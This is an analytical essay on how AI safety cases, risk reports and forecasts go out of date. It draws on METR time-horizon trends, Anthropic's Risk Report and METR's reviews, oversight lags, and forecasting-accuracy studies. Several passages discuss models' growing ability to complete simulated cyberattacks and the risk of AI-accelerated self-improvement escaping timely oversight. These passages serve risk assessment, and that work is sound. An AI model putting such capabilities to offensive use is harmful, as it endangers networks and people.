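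A pace *k* times as fast cuts the doubling time from *T* to *T*/*k* and raises the growth factor over any period to the power *k*. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results since late 2024. At that pace, the time horizon would grow 2.7 times in six months. It would grow 3.6 times at 1.3 times the pace, about 7 times at twice the pace, and about 20 times at three times the pace. Possible growth therefore varies widely across METR's range, even over half a year.

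This calculation is only illustrative, because METR did not base its public estimate on time horizons. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR used an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Growth in the time horizons of public models has sped up much less. Their doubling time fell from 4.2 months to 3.6, an increase in pace of only about 17%. Part of the difference may come from the models each measure includes. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. With the internal models added, the index gives about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

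Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Because METR saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, its assessment is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but the factor of two is much less certain. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

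Measures of pace can also conflict. OpenAI has published figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. METR found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code has fallen between four and ten times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two indexes built on benchmark results show no such acceleration. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, and that using them better raises benchmark scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan similarly says that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. A developer that tracked only the loss would have missed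 those gains and thought its older assessments were more current than they were.

### From capability to risk

Risk does not grow in proportion to time horizon. Suppose that Heron's 5 hours had been its 50% time horizon on intrusion tasks, and that *b* in METR's curve is 1. Heron would then have an 11% chance of completing the 40-hour attack on the electricity grid, even though the attack is eight times as long as its horizon. On METR's trend, the chance would be 28% for a successor released six months later and 56% for one released after a year. Over that year, the chance of success would grow fivefold while the horizon grew tenfold. A time horizon is a poor guide to what a model *cannot* do, because models sometimes complete tasks far longer than their horizon. Repeated attempts would help an attacker somewhat, but less than if the attempts were independent, since GPT-5 failed every time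 on some tasks even though it often completed others of similar length.

The probability of harm also depends on how many people try, whether the model's safeguards stop them, and what defences they meet, so none of these percentages measures it. AISI runs its longer tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The two ranges it was using in May were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started. AISI said its results did not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

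Progress also differs between kinds of work. METR finds similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark trend greatly exaggerates what models do in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work, he calculates that benchmark horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizons for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

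A constant gap of that size would not make a document go out of date more slowly. If real-world horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would double every 3.6 months, and the developer would just start with a larger margin. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, documents about harms that require long, messy work with other people will stay accurate for longer than the table suggests. This is less clear for hacking, where an intruder can usually tell at once whether an attempt worked, and where a model can practise against a program that checks the result.

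Small gains in a model's reliability can matter a great deal when an attack has many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack with 32 steps. If a model completed each step 90% of the time and couldn't retry, it would finish the whole attack in 3% of attempts. At 98% per step, it would finish in 52%. An assessor who tracked only the success rate on single steps would see a modest improvement, even though the full attack had gone from rare to likely. Lewis (2026), in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much, so a small rise in score may reflect a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. Assessors therefore need to translate any growth factor into its effect on the specific task that the safety case relies on a model being unable to do.

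Models have also crossed real thresholds suddenly. No model had completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", until a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessment of the earlier checkpoint would have recorded a score of zero. Access can change just as quickly. In a later analysis, AISI found that the best model with freely downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, down from 6 to 10 months. If a safety case assumes that only vetted customers have a certain hacking ability, that assumption may therefore become false in about half a year, even if the developer never loosens its access rules.

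Progress is also uneven over time because it comes with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the best horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. The current trend would have given about 8. In January, Cotra had forecast a best horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by March she thought that was much too low. METR's November estimate of 27 hours came from a different set of tasks, but it suggests that her January forecast was closer than it looked after one big jump. The formula describes the average over several releases. An assessment may stay nearly current between releases, then fall behind by much of a year's growth on the day a new model comes out.

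The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to a jump of this kind on 1 December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the Centre advised organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The newest of those analyses were eleven months old, and at AISI's February rate the horizon for hacking tasks would have grown fivefold in that time. A cut-off by year is easy to apply but crude. An analysis from 2025 may still hold if it already assumed attackers with very capable AI, and one from last summer is out of date if it assumed they could not get through a hardened network.

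## The delay between measuring a risk and relying on the result

A cut-off by calendar year ignores how old a document's evidence was when the document came out. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how that age builds up, because the company dated the report's coverage and METR later reviewed two of the report's sections.

### From 15 July to 10 November

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August, describing its models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. Its second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), followed on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic filed an amended prospectus saying it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research.

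The table shows estimated capability growth as the July evidence ages, based on the 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models.

| Date | Event | Age of the July evidence | Doublings | Growth in the best public time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report | 30 days | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| 20 October | METR reviews the misalignment section | 97 days | 0.89 | 1.8 times |
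| 5 November | METR reviews the automated research section | 113 days | 1.03 | 2.0 times |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold | 118 days | 1.08 | 2.1 times |

The doubling is in the best models available, not in the July models, so the figures matter to a reader who takes the August report as a picture of what AI can do now. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index gives a similar impression. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on it, which is about a month of progress, though he suspects the score understates Model 2. At that rate, 118 days bring nearly four such gains. In the meantime, Anthropic also issued system cards for new models, including Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, Mythos 5.2.

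METR's review of the August report, published on 5 November, judged models as they stood 113 days earlier. The same day, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, for which it had access to company data until 29 October, about a week before publication. The 118 days in the last row likewise measure the age of the August report, but Anthropic could draw on everything it knew in November when it wrote the filing.

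### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold is "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company treats it as an early warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems largely on their own, may be becoming a problem. A company can cross this threshold well before a catastrophe is likely. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

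In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2", and that it was less confident of this than before. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

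Hardly any of this disagreement comes from the age of the results. The figures behind the 1.97 were in the private report in August, and anyone with access could have done the same calculation on publication day.

The wording accounts for part of it. A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's own main estimate, from the Epoch index, was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval, purely for illustration, as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor was above 2 is roughly 40%. A board member who read "a 40% chance that we have crossed the threshold" would probably ask different questions from one who read "not yet".

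Disclosure accounts for another part, since the public could not see how close Anthropic's private estimate was to the threshold. The rest is a matter of judgement, because Anthropic and METR had to decide whether an uncertain estimate so close to the threshold counted as crossing it, and a newer test result would not have settled that. METR's staff also disagreed about the twofold figure. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. To explain the gap, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

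Newer data did help with one question, whether the acceleration was more than a single jump at Mythos Preview. Brinsa reports that METR considered a lasting change in the trend more likely after taking newer unreleased models into account, although a period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later increase look larger than it was.

Faster publication also cannot remove the lag that comes from measuring the pace of progress, because the measurement itself takes time. A straight trend fitted from the end of October 2025 to 15 July 2026 gives the average pace over eight and a half months, centred on early March. If progress was speeding up throughout, an estimate made on 15 July was already about four months behind. Anthropic had a similar problem in February, when its best estimate, held with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady over the previous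 year or so. METR now finds a faster pace since October 2025, but in February only about four months of data from that faster period existed.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's statement on 10 November that it had met the threshold partly avoids this lag, because the company based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed. In an earlier amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since the first is about a single model and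 the second is about where Anthropic's research is heading.

Anthropic's answer changed from "not yet" in August to "met" in November, but Anthropic had also changed what it was assessing. It is unclear how much of the change three more months of progress explains, and the November statement does not show that the August one was false. Cotra concluded from her METR colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold, but she reached that conclusion in November, when she had the October data.

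Published estimates can mislead in the same way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, about six weeks before METR's report. A system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models put it at about 1.7, and METR then estimated about 1.9. Anthropic's private estimate was already just below two in August, so much of the apparent rise could come from differences in method and from what the company chose to publish. An outsider comparing only the published figures might conclude that research had sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

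### Later evidence that reassured

New evidence can also make an old conclusion safer to rely on. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model was far from able to do so. Anthropic's tests supported this argument poorly, because Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set. On another, it scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

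So the assessment relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. They said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Some had based their views partly on versions that came before the final model.

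METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that, from the report alone, it would probably disagree with the conclusion. It nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 had indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one.

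METR published on 8 May, about ten weeks after Anthropic's report. By then, most of the three months that staff had been asked about had passed. Ten weeks without a report of automation is decent evidence about a model that so many people were using, since any of them could have noticed it. It would be much weaker evidence about Model 2, which outsiders cannot use.

METR also objected that the February argument ignored the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Waiting for more evidence about Opus 4.6 would not have fixed that omission. By August Anthropic had revised the threshold for automated research and had to judge whether the pace of progress had doubled, which a company can observe long before AI replaces its researchers. METR had recommended in its review that Anthropic report more leading indicators, and the 1.97 figure came from one of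 these.

### What the delays buy

Anthropic has 30 days between the coverage date and publication to write and check 186 pages. Errors still get through, such as the miscounted survey answer, and publishing faster would probably let more through. The company could keep a running draft between reports, so that less work falls in the final month. It could also add a dated page on publication day listing new models, incidents and changed safeguards since the coverage date, and whether any of them affects a conclusion. For the August report, that page would have included Opus 5. This short update would need checking too, but much less than the full report.

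Outside review took longer. METR's two reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the report. For the later one, METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The review made public the 1.97 figure and the private hedge, which readers could not have found in the public report. METR could also confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

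A review's depth explains little of the wait, though. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, yet it came out just 16 days before the much deeper one. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Starting a review earlier would save more time than making it shallower. METR got access for its longer investigation on 12 August. If it had started on 15 July, it could have finished the same work four weeks sooner. It would not have needed a finished report to begin studying raw data. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report and recommends that it do so next time. If the trust made a standing request, reviewers could arrange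 access and terms before the coverage period ended.

A much quicker kind of review already exists. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Its summary went into the system card, so readers got an outside opinion when the model was released. METR called the assessment preliminary, and Anthropic was able to edit the text before METR signed off on it. Accepting these limits in exchange for speed is reasonable for a first opinion, particularly if a slower and more independent review follows. The quick review is a poor substitute for the slower one, because METR would not have learned what Anthropic had written privately about its own research by testing a model for ten days.

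Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions to METR's acceleration assessment made it harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. This is a serious concern for safety as well as for business, because faster progress at other labs would also make everyone's assessments go out of date sooner. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

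Unlike the other delays, a redaction lasts indefinitely unless someone sets an end date. Anthropic could set a date for releasing each redacted passage. Benchmark scores for July's models would probably be little use to a rival a year later, while a description of a training method might stay valuable for longer and deserve a later date.

Brinsa argues that if models help build their successors, any oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure. This applies particularly well to Model 2, which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily to write software and generate training data when the public first learned that it existed. An outsider who watches only releases will be late to any risk that comes from internal use, however promptly each system card appears. METR found the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff especially useful, because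 it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic could publish that date for each new model without revealing how it trained the model.

### Yearly reports and interim updates

Governments face the same problem with longer intervals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence by about a hundred experts, backed by some thirty countries. The first edition came out in January 2025, but the experts stopped adding new evidence on 5 December 2024. Between those dates, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model that did much better than its predecessors on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note about the results to the finished report.

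In October 2025 the group began publishing shorter Key Updates between the full editions because, it said, the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management, and the next full report came out in February 2026. A narrow update is quicker to write and agree on than a review of the whole field, but everything outside its subject stays as old as the last full edition. The first Key Update came about eight and a half months after the first report. At the present doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow about fivefold over a gap that long.

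## What happens to forecasts that nobody updates

A forecast, unlike a review of scientific evidence, can go out of date even when nothing happens, because each month that passes without the event leaves less time for it to occur. Anyone relying on an old forecast therefore needs to know how much of its period has passed and what has happened since its last revision.

### Horizon and age

A forecast's horizon is the time left until the outcome, and its age is the time since its author last revised it. Suppose that in January 2026 an analyst gives a 30% chance that thieves will steal the weights of a frontier model by the end of 2027. At first the horizon is 24 months and the age is zero. If she leaves the forecast alone, both are 12 months in January 2027. If she revises it then, the horizon is still 12 months but the age returns to zero.

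Long horizons make forecasting harder because more can happen that nobody could have foreseen, and diligence does not help much with that. Age does harm only if the author has missed something she could have known, such as the fact that a year has gone by without a theft. If the risk is the same every month, a forecast of *p* for an event within *T* months should become, after *t* months without the event:

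1 − (1 − *p*)^((*T* − *t*)/*T*)

If an event has a 30% chance of happening within 24 months and the risk is constant, 12 months without the event lower the chance for the remaining 12 to 1 − √0.7, or about 16%. The chance falls more slowly if the risk is growing, because most of the danger then lies in the later months. The table compares a constant risk with one that doubles every six months, both starting from a 30% forecast over 24 months.

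| Months without the event | Constant risk | Risk that doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 23% | 28% |
| 12 | 16% | 25% |
| 18 | 9% | 17% |
| 24 | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who expects fast-improving AI to help thieves should still lower her forecast after a year without a theft, though she has good reason to lower it only a little. If she was unsure of the monthly risk, she may want to go below the figures in the table, because the lack of thefts suggests that the risk was at the lower end of what she thought possible. All this assumes that somebody would have noticed a theft, and the gap in Anthropic's contractor filters makes that assumption unsafe.

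Forecasters usually measure such errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the right forecast after 12 quiet months is 16% and the analyst's is still 30%, her expected score is 0.155, slightly worse than the 0.137 she would expect with the right forecast. After 23 quiet months the right forecast is 1.5%, and her expected score is more than six times what it would be with that forecast.

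A forecast that falls steadily can look like a mistake to people used to financial markets. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed a wartime forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that dropped almost every day, and pointed out that investors would be surprised by a share price that did the same. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes him, and a reader commenting on it replied with the example of a ten-sided die rolled once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at about 65%, falls to 41% after five rolls without one, and keeps falling until a zero comes up or the rolls run out. In the theft example, one quiet month takes the forecast from 30% to 29%, but there is a 1.5% chance that a theft takes it to 100% instead. The likely small fall and the unlikely large rise balance, so nobody could expect to profit by betting on the fall.

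### Accuracy at different distances

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Its track record, as of around 2023, gives the community's average Brier score on yes-or-no questions at several points before the outcomes were known.

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
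| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | – | – |

The scores in this table mostly reflect how far ahead each forecast was made, rather than the effect of leaving a forecast alone for a year. Each score is for the community prediction as it stood on a particular day, when some users had just updated it. To measure the effect of not updating, we would need to compare the forecasts people had left standing on a single day with the forecasts they would have made afresh that day.

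The rows also cover different questions. Only questions open for at least a year can have a score from a year before resolution, which leaves 334 of the 1,710. Long-lived questions on Metaculus tended to resolve "yes" less often, which makes a good score easier to get. A forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.09 on events that happen 10% of the time, while the best constant forecast for events that happen half the time scores 0.25. This may be why the community did better three years out than one year out.

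PredictionBook, an older and less formal site, shows how badly such comparisons can mislead. Across some 47,500 forecasts, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for questions with less than a year to run and 0.140 for those with more than five. The longer-range forecasts probably scored better because people asked easier questions about the distant future.

The AI column looks worse than the rest, and at one year the community did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. With only 13 questions, two or three surprises would be enough to explain that. Metaculus also ran an algorithm that weighted users by their record and corrected their habitual errors. It scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions at the same date, so the gap came from how the two methods combined the forecasts. Across all questions resolved in 2021, however, the algorithm had almost no advantage,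 scoring 0.107 to the community's 0.108, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. Metaculus stopped relying on the algorithm in November 2024.

### Do people who update more do better?

The best evidence on updating comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast independently on 481 geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. Half the questions ran for less than 81 days. The organisers scored forecasts every day, and each forecast stood until the participant changed it. Participants knew that neglecting their forecasts would hurt their scores.

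Most forecasters hardly updated. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the first one and a single revision. To test whether updating habits were related to accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The split ensured that a few eventful questions could not produce both the updates and the scores. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale above. Their model predicted a score of 0.39 for an otherwise average forecaster who made 1.1 forecasts per question, and 0.33 for one who made 2.8.

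The study scored first and last forecasts separately, which helps test whether frequent updaters were simply better forecasters. Their first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but updating frequency was the best predictor of accuracy on the last forecasts. If frequent updaters had been more skilled in general, their first forecasts should have been better too. They did differ in other ways, since they knew more about politics, scored higher on open-mindedness and clicked on more news links. The finding therefore supports combining two habits, following the news and revising forecasts when the news warrants it. Someone who revised more often without reading anything could not expect the same gain.

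Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate overall, mainly because their first forecasts were already good and needed little correction. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, accuracy worsened by up to 4%. Making each revision 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. Telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would therefore have been bad advice, even though the best forecasters made small ones.

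In about a fifth of cases, forecasters returned to a question and entered the same number again. Those who did this more often were slightly less accurate, after allowing for how often they changed their forecasts. Confirming a forecast is sometimes right, but regular confirmations are poor evidence that a reviewer has been looking for reasons to change it.

The tournament's organisers also randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training in base rates, combining sources and updating. The training improved accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters updated about 15% more often, though chance could explain that difference. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that more frequent updating accounts for 17% of the training's benefit, with an interval from slightly below zero to 35%. Nobody randomly assigned people to update or to stop, so the experiment is only weak evidence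 that updating is one of the reasons the training worked.

### When updating adds noise

Among superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each season, the benefit of further updating was much weaker. After they joined teams with each other, they made 5.1 forecasts per question, and the link between update frequency and accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that each extra revision helps less as people update more, and might even reduce accuracy. Someone who has looked at a question only once in three months has probably missed something, but checking again after a week carries more risk of reacting to news that means little.

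Another sign of noise was that forecasts in the tournament moved more than their initial uncertainty justified. Only the forecasts of people who made small revisions moved by about the right amount. This seems to conflict with the finding that slightly larger revisions would have helped, but both can be true if forecasters sometimes overreacted to news that soon reversed and at other times revised too little in response to lasting news.

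*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether the community prediction lags. If it did, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another the next, as latecomers caught up. Instead, across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a forecast that rose one day was more likely to fall the next. This pattern was strongest on questions with few forecasts, where one person's odd number can move the median until others correct it. Questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, but it was gone after two days.

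That is a good result for Metaculus, but the test could not detect most kinds of neglect. It measures momentum by comparing forecasts from one day to the next, so a forecast that nobody touches for six months shows none. It might also miss a median that had fallen a month behind the facts. The test is best at detecting a crowd that pays attention but reacts a little late.

Comparing different questions can wrongly suggest that updating makes forecasts worse. On nearly 1,400 resolved Metaculus questions, the community scored worse where its prediction had moved more, with a correlation of about 0.26. This is probably because surprising questions cause both the movement and the poor score, much as patients who see a doctor often are less healthy than those who don't.

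### Giving old forecasts less weight

Someone who combines many people's forecasts can give older ones less weight, which limits the damage from neglect without persuading anybody to update. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this in the same tournament, against a prediction market in which participants traded on the outcomes. Market prices beat a simple average of people's forecasts. Forecasts from teams beat the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for systematic error. Because they made the three changes together, the result does not show how much the discount for age contributed. The teams' biggest advantage came at the beginning of long questions, when few forecasts were old, so the other two changes or the teamwork probably explain much of their lead over the market.

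Patricia O'Brien found in 1988 that the most recent analyst's forecast of a company's earnings was at least as accurate as the mean or median of all the analysts' forecasts. Averages usually beat individual forecasts because separate errors partly cancel, so a single forecast needs some large advantage to match them, most obviously its recency. But the latest analyst has usually read the earlier forecasts as well as the latest news, and may have published because there was news. Economists also often leave their forecasts unchanged. Atanasov and colleagues, citing 2013 work by Andrade and Le Bihan, note that even professional forecasters are frequently inattentive.

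Metaculus numbers its users' latest forecasts from 1 (the oldest) to *N* (the newest) and gives forecast *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten hold about 43% of the total weight and the oldest fifty hold less than 4%. Roughly √*N* people, ten in this case, need to update to change the community prediction substantially. The formula adapts well to a burst of news because the people who update in response soon outweigh the rest.

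Its weakness is that it uses the order of forecasts and ignores their dates. If 100 people forecast in January and nobody updates, the newest ten forecasts still hold 43% of the weight in December, when they are eleven months old. A more refined method estimates when the pattern of forecasts last shifted and gives most weight to those made since. That helps when some people have reacted to an event and others haven't, but no weighting scheme can account for news that came out after the last forecast.

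Metaculus now withdraws forecasts automatically, using an expiry rule that safety documents could copy. By default, a forecast lapses once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since the user last updated or reaffirmed it. The user gets a reminder email beforehand. After the forecast lapses, it no longer counts towards the community prediction, and the user earns no score for the question until they forecast again. Past forecasts keep their scores, so users can't erase poor scores by withdrawing.

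On a 24-month question, the default interval is about 73 days. In the theft example, a constant-risk forecast would have needed to fall only from 30% to about 27.5% by then, so the forecast expires before it is far out of date. The rule works less well for fast-moving subjects, because the interval depends on the length of the question. A forecast on a five-year question stands for six months, during which the best models' time horizon would more than triple at METR's current rate. Users can also renew a forecast with one click, without rethinking it, and the tournament's evidence on confirmations suggests that some will. They can also change the percentage that sets the interval.

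### AI forecasts that nobody revised

A set of AI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT came out, went almost three years without an update. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of their near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025.

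In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across the olympiad and these tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

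Anyone who still quoted the 2.3% forecast in early 2025 would have been badly misled, but the tournament can't show how much of the error came from the forecast being out of date. Participants may have misjudged the evidence they had in 2022, or later advances may have been impossible to foresee, and nobody asked the same people again in 2024. Four related questions about AI are also little evidence, because if models improved faster than expected in general, all four forecasts would miss together.

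The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So an old forecast may overestimate progress as well as underestimate it. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend. This supports mechanical updating, since a program can extend a trend every day at almost no cost, though the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

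A survey of one-year forecasts shows the effects of stale information more clearly. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them fairly junior and expecting fast progress, forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting figure in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
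|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, later updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.60, later updated to 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, later updated to 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer for everyday tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
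| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on mathematics and research tasks, too low on hacking and revenue, and too high on software repair and public concern. The hacking error matters most for a safety case like Heron's, because a developer who planned around the median forecast would have expected models to fail 38% of the hacking competition tasks at the end of the year, but they failed 18%.

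For the revenue question, we can estimate how much of the error came from an outdated input and how much from misjudged growth. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and the result. The other 60% of the gap came from revenue growing faster than respondents expected. Using a figure that was four months out of date therefore seems to have caused a large part of the error, though this split is rough because respondents might have reasoned differently with a better figure, and some may have misunderstood what the question meant by revenue.

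Starting from an outdated figure can lower a forecast, but the result may still be too high. The organisers updated the software-repair figure several weeks after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced o3, but some respondents still reasoned from the older 55%. The median forecast was nevertheless too high because other errors raised it. Companies face the same difficulty when they follow the EU's code of practice, which asks them to estimate when their models will reach a higher level of risk.

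Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict the longest time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year, at 80% reliability. The best result at that point was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to both year-end forecasts.

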